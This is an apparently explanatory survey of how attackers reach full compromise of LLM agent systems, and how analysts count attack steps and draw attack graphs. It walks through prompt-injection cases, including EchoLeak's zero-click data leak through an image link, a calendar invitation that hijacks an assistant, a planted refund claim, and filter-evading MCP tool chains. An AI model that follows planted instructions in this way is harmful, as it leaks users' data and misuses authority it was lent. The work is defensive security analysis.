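# Fast attack paths to full compromise in LLM agent systems, and what the number of steps says about risk

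## Agents, borrowed authority and full compromise

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling software tools until it has finished a task. People use agents to write code, answer mail, search company files and operate web browsers. These tasks require access to things that belong to someone else, such as a user's mailbox or an account on a company server, and an attacker who can influence the agent can use that access. Security analysts describe such an attack as a path, an ordered series of steps from the attacker's starting position to a goal. In agent systems, the attacker may start with only the ability to send an email.

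### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either requests a tool call, for example to read a file, or writes a message to the user, which ends the loop. When the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

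The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context (all the text the model receives in one call), executes tool calls and enforces permissions. The model retains nothing between calls. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as Oₜ = m(Cₜ), where m is the model, Cₜ is the context at step t and Oₜ is the output. The harness then builds the next context from that output. Anyone who can write into Cₜ can therefore influence Oₜ and, through it, every later context.

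Some of that text lasts longer than a single task. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses compress old history into summaries, and some agents write notes to files that later sessions read. These summaries and notes can also preserve an attacker's text. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that poisoned memory was one of the attack methods.

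Credentials and delegation also matter for security. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens an agent uses to identify itself to other services. An agent delegates when it hands a task, and often some of its authority, to another agent. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a job and delegates the pieces to other agents, called workers.

For example, a mail-reading assistant at a small company might read an employee's inbox each morning, draft and send replies, and keep notes for the next day. It can't access the company's document server, so it delegates that work to a worker agent, which can run scripts on the server under its own account. When a customer emails to ask for the current price list, the assistant reads the mail and passes a task to the worker, the worker fetches the file, and the assistant sends it. In this routine exchange, a stranger's text triggers an action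 on an internal server and crosses several trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different authority. One lies between the outside mail and the assistant's context, another between the assistant and the worker, and another between the worker and the server.

### Prompt injection and the confusable deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, shared document or email. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect case as a mismatch of authority among a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source with no right to direct either of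 them. The outside source is not always a criminal. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending prompts to AI agents to try to get local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software weakness in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix exists for current language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which text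 is instructions and which is data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same root cause, a context that mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them.

Harnesses do label the text. Codex, for instance, attaches a role to each item, and the model should give system messages more weight than the user's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track such labels internally. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then fed in text whose label and style disagreed. In one conversation, text that read like the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, when it was labelled as user input. Across 1,000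 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but when they changed the style of one type of attack and kept its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Models seem to rely heavily on style to identify a text's role, which the labels are supposed to determine.

Whether the problem is permanent is still an open question. David C thinks it may never go away entirely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and says prevention is impossible in the general case, though it grants that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter under that post objected that nobody has proved the general claim, and that a model built on something other than a single stream of tokens might keep instructions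 and data apart. The objection seems right, but it is of little help to anyone running today's agents.

David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a party with low privileges tricks into using them. On this view, the damage from an injection depends on what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and has little to do with how clever the planted text is. David C repeats a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly to the mail assistant, the rule would cut it off from the worker whenever it read a stranger's message. The customer would then get no price list unless a person stepped in. Companies presumably deploy agents that break the rule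 to avoid this loss of usefulness.

### A goal state named in advance

Before the analysis begins, the analyst chooses a set G of system states that count as the attacker's goal, such as those in which the attacker controls every agent or an administrator account. Full compromise occurs when the system first enters G. For the mail assistant, G contains every state in which the attacker can run scripts of their choice on the document server under the worker's account.

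Several events fall short of this. The attacker's mail may reach the assistant's context and have no effect; *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A foothold is the attacker's first influence over one agent. Bazinska and colleagues give a criterion that fits it: an attacker exploits the model when the output from the poisoned context differs from the output under normal operation. Model outputs vary from run to run anyway, so in practice the attacker's text must have caused the difference. This criterion is easy to meet, since it is enough for the assistant to word one reply the way the attacker wanted.

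A single harmful action is worse than a foothold but may not give the attacker any further control. For example, the assistant might forward one confidential message and then go back to handling the employee's mail. In a partial hijack, the attacker keeps steering an agent but cannot get past some boundary. The assistant might follow the attacker's instructions all morning while the worker rejects every task except fetching price lists.

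None of this ranks the events by harm. One forwarded message could ruin the company while the document server stays safe, so "no full compromise" means only that the attacker did not reach G. An analyst can also abuse the choice of G, making any system look fragile with an easy goal or sound with a remote one. Fixing the goal beforehand stops anyone from changing it after seeing the results, but the goal may still be badly chosen. Two surveys recommend specifying more than a goal. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 197 works on multi-agent systems in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), want a threat model to state what the attacker controls and which party and property the defence protects. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents that use tools, asks that each test scenario specify its preconditions, target effect, privileged boundary and stop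 conditions. If an organisation fears more than one outcome, it makes sense to name several goals and analyse each separately.

### Three cases

Ye and colleagues tested whether an agent with access to a command line and a local file of secrets could be made to upload the file to a remote server while summarising a web page. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%; a stronger attack succeeded in 56–70%. If the attacker's goal is to get the file off the machine, each success is a full compromise. If the goal is control of the system, the leak is a single harmful action, and what comes next depends on the contents of the file. Dehghantanha separates goals that deliver impact from enablers, which expand an attacker's leverage. Leaking a price list does its damage immediately, while leaking an administrator password may let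 the attacker take control just by logging in, without any further use of the agents.

The coding agent that runs an attacker's program is harder to classify. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then attacked the same mode and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small sample. According to Heaton, Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful. His attack therefore counts as a compromise if the definition is based on the state of the machine, but not if it requires the model to have obeyed a malicious order.

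Whether running a hostile program amounts to full compromise depends on what the program can reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the system's credentials. An attacker who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them, so running a program there came close to full compromise. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of reach, some of them into a vault that only a separate proxy can query. The same program could no longer steal a token, but it could presumably still damage the code repository, because the agent can push changes without handling one. In the new design, running the program may therefore be enough for an attacker who wants to alter source code, but it is only a foothold for one who wants control of the account.

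In a system with an orchestrator, one takeover can meet the strictest goal. An attacker who controls the orchestrator controls all of the workers without injecting anything into them, but only if every worker accepts the orchestrator's tasks without checking where they came from. If the workers enforce their own limits, the attacker gets only what those limits permit, which is a partial hijack. The attacker doesn't always need to control the orchestrator. Yang and colleagues trace an attack in which outside content enters a system and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send mail. Each handoff looks valid on its own, and the violation is visible only when someone traces origin and authority along the whole chain. The mail assistant is a small orchestrator of this kind, with one worker whose account on the document server is the attacker's goal.

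### Why the fastest path matters

An agent that reads outside content and holds real authority will nearly always have some path to the attacker's goal, whether the system is careful or careless, so asking only whether a path exists does little to help a defender choose between systems. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put an attacker's chance of success at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, the lowest of any model it compared. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. In a coding test that gave the attacker 200 attempts at each scenario, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Added safeguards cut that to 4, and in a separate browser test the strongest set stopped every attack. These are large improvements, but Rehberger's result also came after a score of zero.

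Time distinguishes them better. Suppose a hostile message reaches the mail assistant at three in the morning, the assistant delegates at once, and the worker runs the attacker's script two minutes after the mail arrived. An alarm takes five minutes to reach the person on duty, who needs ten more to suspend the worker's account. However good the alarm is, the suspension comes thirteen minutes too late. If the company stops the assistant from delegating overnight, the attacker must instead plant a note in its memory and wait for the morning session. The path still exists, but the person on duty now has hours to respond to the same alarm. Yang and colleagues state the general condition that prevention requires intervening before the effect becomes irreversible. Longer attacks can also be easier to detect. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may expose an attack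 early.

Defenders need to be able to contain an attack within the time the fastest path takes, even if attackers more often complete a slower one. Dehghantanha proposes two measures, one for the attack and one for the defence. Privilege-escalation distance is the fewest links between untrusted input and a privileged action, and time-to-contain is the interval from the start of an incident to its containment. The first is a count and the second is a duration, so a defender cannot compare them without knowing what one link represents and how long it takes.

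## What counts as a step

Dehghantanha's privilege-escalation distance counts links, but analysts mean at least six different things by "link" or "step". The same attack can count as one step or sixty, depending on the unit. Two counts are comparable only if they use the same unit, starting position and goal.

### Six units

An attacker action is something the attacker does to reach a particular victim, such as sending an email or sharing a document. The term excludes everything the agent does afterwards, and usually the weeks the attacker spent designing the email.

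A model call is one request to the model and the output it returns, called a completion. The number of model calls can differ from the number of tool calls. In *VAST* (2026), a set of test environments for language models acting as attackers, one completion can contain several tool calls, and the harness runs at most eight of them. The harness also counts requests separately. A tool call that sends twenty web requests in parallel would add twenty to this count, and a call that the harness rejects before it reaches the target still adds one.

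Analysts can also count each time data or a request crosses a trust boundary. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a method for stripping private data out of tool calls, places trust boundaries between user and agent, between agent and tool, and between one agent and another. According to the paper, one user request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, all of which might cross the same boundary. The analyst has to decide whether to count these as one crossing or many. Counting each boundary once seems better for judging a design, because repeated calls to a tool rarely give an attacker any authority that the first call did not. The direction of a crossing also matters, because a privacy tool checks what the agent sends out, but an indirect injection often comes in with a tool's result.

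The other two units are kill-chain stages and observable events. A stage is a phase of an attack, named after what the attacker achieves, such as gaining access or keeping it. An observable event is anything that leaves a trace in a log the defender can read, so the number of events depends on whose logs are counted.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, recorded several of these totals for the same set of runs. They planted text in the working environments of Claude Code and Codex while the agents did jobs such as reconciling orders or reviewing code, and kept 479 successful attacks. Runs averaged about 60 recorded events and 25 tool calls. Attacked runs averaged 3.4 "boundary actions", which are messages or tool calls that could affect another system, leave a lasting change or deliver a result, and 2.4 of those advanced the attack. They also counted "material steps",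 which take in, pass on or act on the planted text's influence. Half of the attacks had three material steps, and 38% had four or more. These shares can't be used to estimate how long such attacks usually are, because the researchers discarded single-step attacks and used step count when choosing among the rest.

A boundary action differs from a trust-boundary crossing. Liu and colleagues don't count read-only operations or calls to sub-agents as boundary actions. When the mail assistant hands a task to its worker, the request therefore crosses a trust boundary without adding a boundary action. In an attack graph, which maps a system's possible attack paths, what counts as a step depends on which of these conventions the analyst uses.

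### The promptware kill chain

Defenders have long divided conventional intrusions into stages and called the sequence a kill chain. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, adapted the idea to language models in January 2026. Promptware is their word for any input meant to exploit a model so that it misuses its application's permissions. Their first version had five stages. The February revision, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), has seven:

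1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, typically through a jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats safety training.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked agent finds out which tools, files and services it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text outlives a single exchange, for instance in a mailbox, a document store or the agent's memory.
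5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker can edit.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, users or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a money transfer.

A harmful attack needs the first and last stages of this chain but may not need any in between. Nassi and colleagues point out that escalation can be skipped if the planted text asks for something the model would do anyway. Reconnaissance is also optional, since an attacker may already know the product. Command and control depends on persistence, because something has to remain in place to fetch the next instruction. Persistence requires a store that the agent will read again, and lateral movement requires a connection to somewhere else. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, adds that the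 stages need not run in order. For example, an email worm persists and spreads at the same time when it lands in the next victim's mailbox.

The February version reviews 36 incidents and studies and counts the stages each one covered.

| Stages covered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Four | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Five | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
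| Six or seven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks reviewed | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Attacks had two or three stages in 2023 and up to five by 2024, and none has had all seven. Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, and the table has only three attacks from 2023. The average then rose only from 3.75 stages in 2024 to 3.95 in 2025–2026, so the growth was less steady than Brodt and colleagues take it to be. Many of the 36 attacks are researchers' demonstrations, so the table partly reflects what researchers chose to build and publish.

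The paper's total for attacks with four or more stages is fifteen in the introduction, twenty-one in the abstract and twenty-two if one adds up the table. The table lists fifteen such attacks for 2025–2026 alone, and twenty-one is the number of attacks of any length in that period, so the two smaller totals may be mistakes. Twenty-two is the figure to use because readers can check it against the table's rows.

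Stage counts also depend on how finely the framework divides an attack. In October 2024 a researcher planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from a web page. In the framework's January version, such remote control is an advanced form of persistence, but in the February version it is a separate stage, so the same attack has one more stage.

### Longer attacks and harder attacks

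A five-stage attack is harder than a three-stage one when the attacker needs every stage to reach the goal, because each added stage can fail. Many stages are optional, though. An attacker who can already steal today's mail might add persistence to steal tomorrow's as well, and if the persistence fails, the theft of today's mail has still succeeded.

In one attack on Google's assistant, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the user later asks about upcoming meetings, the assistant reads the instructions, waits for an ordinary reply such as "thanks", then opens Zoom and streams video of the user. Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack, all of which follow from the one invitation. The attack got that far because the assistant had permission to open other applications, and there would have been fewer stages if it had been confined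 to the calendar. The number of stages therefore partly measures what the application lets an attacker do. Brodt and colleagues use it this way, treating an application that permits all seven stages as riskier than one that permits only the first.

The agent also takes many of an attack's steps itself. In one attack that Liu and colleagues recorded, an agent was processing refunds for a shop when a tool returned a response containing a planted claim that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, accepted the claim and paid out $3,612.59 again, three material steps after the text came in. The attacker had placed the text beforehand and could not intervene during the run. Each of the agent's steps could still have failed, and only tests of real tool-call chains can show how often such steps fail.

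By Brodt and colleagues' count, an attacker who controls a whole machine can have completed fewer stages than one who only steers a chatbot. In attacks on Claude's computer-use mode and on the coding agent Devin, planted text led the agent to run a program, and ordinary malware then gave the attacker remote control and a lasting presence on the machine. Brodt and colleagues don't count this as promptware command and control, because it happens outside the model.

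### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is hard to describe with a single step count. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Microsoft fixed the flaw that May, a month before the details came out, and reported no attacks on customers. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker only had to send one email.

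The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieves it along with internal documents. The email gets past Microsoft's injection filter because it is worded as if for a human reader. The model follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive material from its context into the web address of an image in the answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click anything. Copilot's page blocks images from unapproved sites, so the address points to a Microsoft Teams service that the page allows. That service passes the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

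Published accounts divide this sequence in different ways. Ravia describes a main chain of three vulnerabilities and lists four safeguards that the chain defeated. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) presents the sequence as three bypasses, as four steps, as a five-part flow and as a table of about six rows. The totals below use the definitions above.

| Unit | EchoLeak | What the count includes |
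|---|---|---|
| Attacker actions | 1 | The email |
| Model calls | At least 1 | The answer to the employee's question |
| Tool calls | 0 or 1 | Copilot's retrieval of the email, if retrieval counts as a tool call |
| Trust-boundary crossings | 4 | Outside mail to Copilot's context; Copilot to browser; browser to Teams service; Teams service to attacker |
| Kill-chain stages | 3 or 4 | Initial access, persistence and data theft, with or without privilege escalation |
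| Observable events | 2 to 5 | Mail delivery and the browser's request; with Microsoft's own logs, also the retrieval, the answer and the Teams service's request |

Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, but the escalation stage is disputable. McHugh separates attacks that overcome a model's refusals from those that misuse access the agent already has, and considers EchoLeak mainly a misuse of access. If escalation requires a jailbreak, EchoLeak has three stages.

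The EchoLeak attack chain also grew longer as Aim's researchers made it easier to use, because the steps they added removed actions the victim had to take. In the first working version, Copilot displayed a link and the employee had to click it. The researchers replaced the link with an image, but the page blocked unapproved sites, so they searched the approved ones for a way around the block. One route required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, so they used the Teams service, which required nothing from the employee. The research was the difficult part, but an attacker has to do it only once and can then attack each new victim with one email.

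The stage count does not show whether an attack needs the user to act. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that EchoLeak targeted. It also started with an email, but it ended with a link the user had to click. Brodt and colleagues assign both attacks the same four stages, although a wary employee could have stopped only the earlier one.

Even the number of attacker actions depends partly on the attacker's choices. A "zero-click" attack on Copilot still requires an employee to ask a question that brings up the attacker's email. To make this more likely, Aim's researchers wrote one long email covering many workplace topics. Ravia notes that an attacker could send many separate emails instead. That would take more attacker actions and might well make the attack easier to notice, but the path from any one email to the stolen data would be the same.

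### Choosing a unit

The trust-boundary crossing is the most useful unit for a design review. Designers can count crossings from a diagram before the system exists, and the count doesn't change when a model splits its work into more calls. Each crossing is also a place to put a control. In EchoLeak, the first such place is where outside mail joins internal documents in Copilot's context. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of that context in some situations, though Copilot's answers may then overlook something relevant. The number of crossings doesn't measure how good the controls are; EchoLeak made four crossings and defeated every safeguard it met.

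For monitoring, a step should be an observable event. Monitoring can help a defender prevent the compromise only if an event happens before the goal state and looks different from normal work. An EchoLeak victim's employer might have seen an email arrive and a browser contact a Microsoft address, neither of which is unusual. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an even less visible attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's research agent. The service's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so the employer's monitoring might have recorded no outgoing request. The number of events also does not convert directly into time. Dehghantanha notes that planted text can sit for hours or days before anything triggers it.

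The two units can give quite different results for the same system. In the attack on the mail assistant, the hostile message crosses all three trust boundaries on its way to the document server, so a reviewer would count three places to put a control. But if the company logs only the scripts that run on the server, its monitoring can't detect anything until the attacker's script runs, and by then the compromise is complete. Logging the tasks the assistant delegates would give the person on duty one earlier event to act on.

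## Drawing an agent system as an attack graph

The mail assistant has only one worker, so an analyst can find its attack paths by hand. In a system with a dozen agents and fifty tools, an analyst working by hand will miss some. Network defenders have faced the same problem since the 1990s, and they deal with it by drawing attack graphs, which show a system's possible attack paths and the conditions each step needs. Dehghantanha's privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest path through such a graph, so leaving a connection out of the graph can make a system look safer than it is.

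### Facts, rules and goals

An attack graph starts from facts, which are statements about the system that hold before the attack. For the mail assistant, an analyst might write down five:

1. Anyone can send the assistant mail.
2. The assistant's model sometimes follows instructions planted in mail.
3. The assistant can pass tasks to the worker.
4. The worker accepts those tasks without checking where they came from.
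5. The worker can run scripts on the document server.

A rule specifies what an attacker gains when certain preconditions hold. One rule might be that if outsiders can send text to an agent and its model follows planted instructions, an attacker can steer the agent. Facts 1 and 2 satisfy both preconditions, so the attacker can steer the assistant, which is an intermediate goal. Another rule combines that goal with facts 3, 4 and 5 to give the final goal, running scripts of the attacker's choice on the document server. If a step is one application of a rule, this path has two steps, although it crosses three trust boundaries.

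A rule applies only if all its preconditions hold, but if several rules lead to the same goal, the attacker needs only one of them. Suppose the worker also took tasks from a shared folder that outsiders could write to. If the company made the worker check where the assistant's tasks came from, fact 4 would no longer hold, but the attacker could still use the folder. With both paths on the graph, the company could see that this fix alone is not enough.

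The attack tree is an older and simpler drawing, with the attacker's goal at its root, subgoals below it and basic actions as its leaves. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to Weiss's 1991 threat logic trees, which resemble the fault trees that safety engineers use. Unlike a tree, a graph lets several paths share an intermediate goal.

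*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) automated this reasoning for computer networks. MulVAL takes facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language, and applies the rules until they produce no new facts. The initial facts come from scanners that list each machine's software, known vulnerabilities and connections. After the scans, the analysis takes seconds for a network of thousands of machines. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a policy violation caused by software vulnerabilities, and the administrators took steps to fix it.

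### State graphs and attribute graphs

In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, and each edge is an action that changes it. In an attribute graph, each node describes a single condition, such as "the attacker steers the assistant", and the edges show which conditions lead to which. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 kinds of graph, notes that earlier surveys called these two types state-enumeration graphs and dependency graphs.

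A state graph can be far larger than an attribute graph because a system with n yes-or-no conditions has up to 2ⁿ states. Ten conditions can produce 1,024 states. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) compared the two approaches on a network of five machines. An earlier tool had spent two hours producing a state graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges, whereas the paper's method needed at most 229 nodes. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (2006), Ou, Boyer and McQueen found that a state graph of ten machines had 10 million edges. They extended MulVAL to draw attribute graphs and handled 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time. They describe a state graph as showing how an attack can happen and an attribute graph as showing why it can.

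The saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses anything they have gained. Ammann and colleagues defend this assumption for networks. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers, and the assumption could plausibly fit every one. But they say they don't model an attacker getting caught.

Monotonicity fits agents less well. A harness may drop the planted text when it summarises old history, or the session may end before the attacker has written anything to memory. An access token can expire, and the person on duty can suspend the worker's account. An attribute graph would still show the attacker in control after any of these events. It helps identify which conditions make an attack possible, but it can't show whether the defender will act in time. For a system as small as the mail assistant, an analyst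 could build a state graph that includes "foothold lost" and "account suspended". Researchers have also put times on the edges of such graphs, which a later section covers.

### A trip planner in ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL to systems of several LLM agents, using four modules. The Agent Modeler turns a description of the application into facts about which agents exist, which tools they have, who sends data to whom and which agents can reach the internet. The Vulnerability Mapper looks up each agent's model in a database of known attacks and adds a fact for every relevant entry. The Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL on these facts, using rules the researchers wrote for agents. The Attack Graph Analyzer lists the paths and scores them.

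One of the two test applications plans trips. A city-selection agent reads the user's request and extracts the destination, dates and interests. A travel-research agent then searches the web and compiles a guide, which an itinerary agent turns into a day-by-day plan. The attacker wants the plan to send the traveller somewhere dangerous. All three agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the database lists a suitable attack on that model for each step.

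| Agent | Facts about the agent | Goal the attacker needs first | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| City selection | Takes the user's request; its model has a known weakness to malicious links; no filter on its input | None | The agent is open to prompt injection |
| Travel research | Receives the city-selection agent's output; its model has a known weakness to malicious outside contacts; can reach the internet | Prompt injection of the city-selection agent | The agent acts beyond its task |
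| Itinerary | Receives the research agent's output; its model has a known weakness to crafted web content; writes the final answer | Research agent acting beyond its task | False information reaches the user, the final goal |

The complete graph has 18 nodes: twelve facts, three rules and three goals. Each rule combines four facts, and the rules for the research and itinerary agents also require the goal from the row above. If the developers add an input filter to the city-selection agent, one of that agent's facts disappears, and the whole path disappears with it. The graph therefore represents the filter as perfect, although real filters can be bypassed, as the EchoLeak email bypassed Microsoft's.

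The path also starts later than a real attack would. In Gandhi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker adds an instruction to the traveller's own request, but the twelve facts don't include how the attacker gets access to that request, or that the attacker controls the website the research agent visits. By contrast, the example graph in Ou, Boyer and McQueen's paper has a fact that places the attacker on the internet. Adding the attacker's starting position could well lengthen the trip planner's path from three steps to four or five.

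Names also have to match exactly from one fact to the next. The published list shortens the names of two agents in some places, presumably to fit the page. MulVAL would treat each spelling as a different agent, so anyone who ran the list as printed would get only the first of the three goals. The same kind of mismatch in a company's inventory could remove a real path from its graph without any warning.

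### How ATAG scores a path

ATAG gives each vulnerability a score equal to its attack success rate. It scores a step by multiplying together the scores of the step's preconditions, including any earlier goals, and a score for the rule itself. If several rules lead to the same goal, it uses the highest-scoring one. The path's score is the score of its final goal.

Gandhi and colleagues don't report path scores, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the three attacks on the trip planner succeed 60%, 50% and 90% of the time, and each rule has a score of 1. The goals then score 0.6, 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) and 0.27 (0.30 × 0.9). If the attacks are independent, 0.27 is also the probability that all three succeed.

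This works because the trip planner's goals form a single line. In the other test application, an orchestrator delegates to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer email, and the attacker wants to steal data from the mailbox. Under the published rules, the theft depends on five earlier goals, some of which are preconditions of several others. For example, injecting instructions into the orchestrator is a direct precondition of three goals, and its score enters the calculation each time. If each of the six attacks worked half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed would be 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64. ATAG's formula gives 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is a sixteenth of the correct value.

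The email application also shows how a step count can mislead. ATAG defines a path as a chain in which each goal is a precondition of the next rule. Injecting the orchestrator is a direct precondition of the theft, so one valid path has two steps, even though the attacker has to reach all six goals. A real attacker may not need all six, however. Gandhi and colleagues' attack used one email to extract the agents' instructions and another to steal data, and their rules require the extraction. An attacker who guessed how the application worked could presumably skip it.

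ATAG also scores individual agents by multiplying the success rate of attacks on an agent by its number of connections to other agents. The number of connections is a crude measure of harm. In the email application, the orchestrator has four connections and the drafting agent has three, but the drafting agent is the one that sends out the stolen data.

The success rates are the weakest part. The database's 44 records, covering 37 model versions, came from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. One record gives 64% for an attack on a small Llama model through a poisoned document store, but the rate might be quite different in an application with other tools and filters. The record for one attack that the researchers ran themselves, on the email application, has no success rate. Yang and colleagues add that published success rates measure different events, so multiplying them may give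 a number with no clear meaning. Records are also specific to a model version, so a new model has none, and its graph would be empty only because nobody had added any attacks yet.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. This is weak evidence because they wrote the rules to describe those same attacks on two applications. A better test would be whether the rules predict an attack on an application they had never seen.

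### Reference paths in two surveys

An analyst can start by looking for known types of path. Dehghantanha describes five, which he says cover most observed exploits. Yang and colleagues describe eight for multi-agent systems. The last column of the table shows roughly how the two lists correspond.

| Dehghantanha's path | What happens | Nearest path in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt to tool | A user's text makes the agent misuse a tool | None, if there is only one agent |
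| Outside content to tool | The agent reads planted text and acts on it with a tool | Admission and compositional injection |
| Cross-tool pivot | One tool prepares the conditions for abusing another | Delegation and authority escalation, if different agents hold the tools |
| Index poisoning | A planted document enters a search index and a later query retrieves it | Propagation and persistence |
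| Multi-agent hop | A hijacked agent sends malicious messages to others | Propagation and persistence, or delegation and authority escalation |

Some of Yang and colleagues' paths, such as manipulating a vote, have no counterpart in Dehghantanha's list because they need a group of agents. Real attacks can also combine paths. The attack on the mail assistant, for example, goes from outside content to the assistant and then to the worker.

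The surveys differ more in what they record along the path. Dehghantanha's graph has a node for each stage of the system and an edge wherever one stage can influence another. He treats the graph as fixed for a given deployment and gives every edge the same length unless the analyst specifies otherwise. An analyst can therefore use a design diagram to measure the privilege-escalation distance before anyone runs the system.

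Yang and colleagues follow a single execution from the attacker's starting position to the security failure and note each kind of boundary it crosses. Tracing origin and authority this way exposes attacks like the relayed one described earlier, in which every handoff looks valid on its own.

In the mail assistant example, a customer's request for a price list and an attacker's request to run a script both go from the mail to the assistant, then to the worker and the server. They follow the same edges on Dehghantanha's graph, so a company could increase the distance only by making both requests harder. If the worker had information about where a task came from, it could fetch the price list for a stranger but refuse to run the script. That information has to survive every handoff, though, and Yang and colleagues warn that summaries and delegation can lose it. It seems sensible to use the fixed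 graph when designing the system and to trace origin and authority once the system is running.

### Missing edges

Wachter notes that a 2005 review of network attack graphs listed gathering the information for a graph as a problem, and that researchers had only partly solved it by 2023. Agents make it harder because they choose their tools while they run, so some edges don't appear in the code.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden operation into a file and the second to run that file, because the filter checks only the text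 of the command. Neither tool's code calls the other, so a conventional map of function calls has no edge between them.

Zha and colleagues built a program, SCAN-MCP, to find such edges from the tools' code and descriptions. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it uses a language model to judge whether one tool's output or side effects could feed the other or make it usable. It then keeps the chains that begin with untrusted input, end in a harmful operation and use at most four tools. On 10,121 public servers with 90,200 tools, it reported 27,123 possible flaws, 8,422 of them in chains of tools. The researchers tested the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 chains. In all 19, the last tool could not produce the harmful effect on its own.

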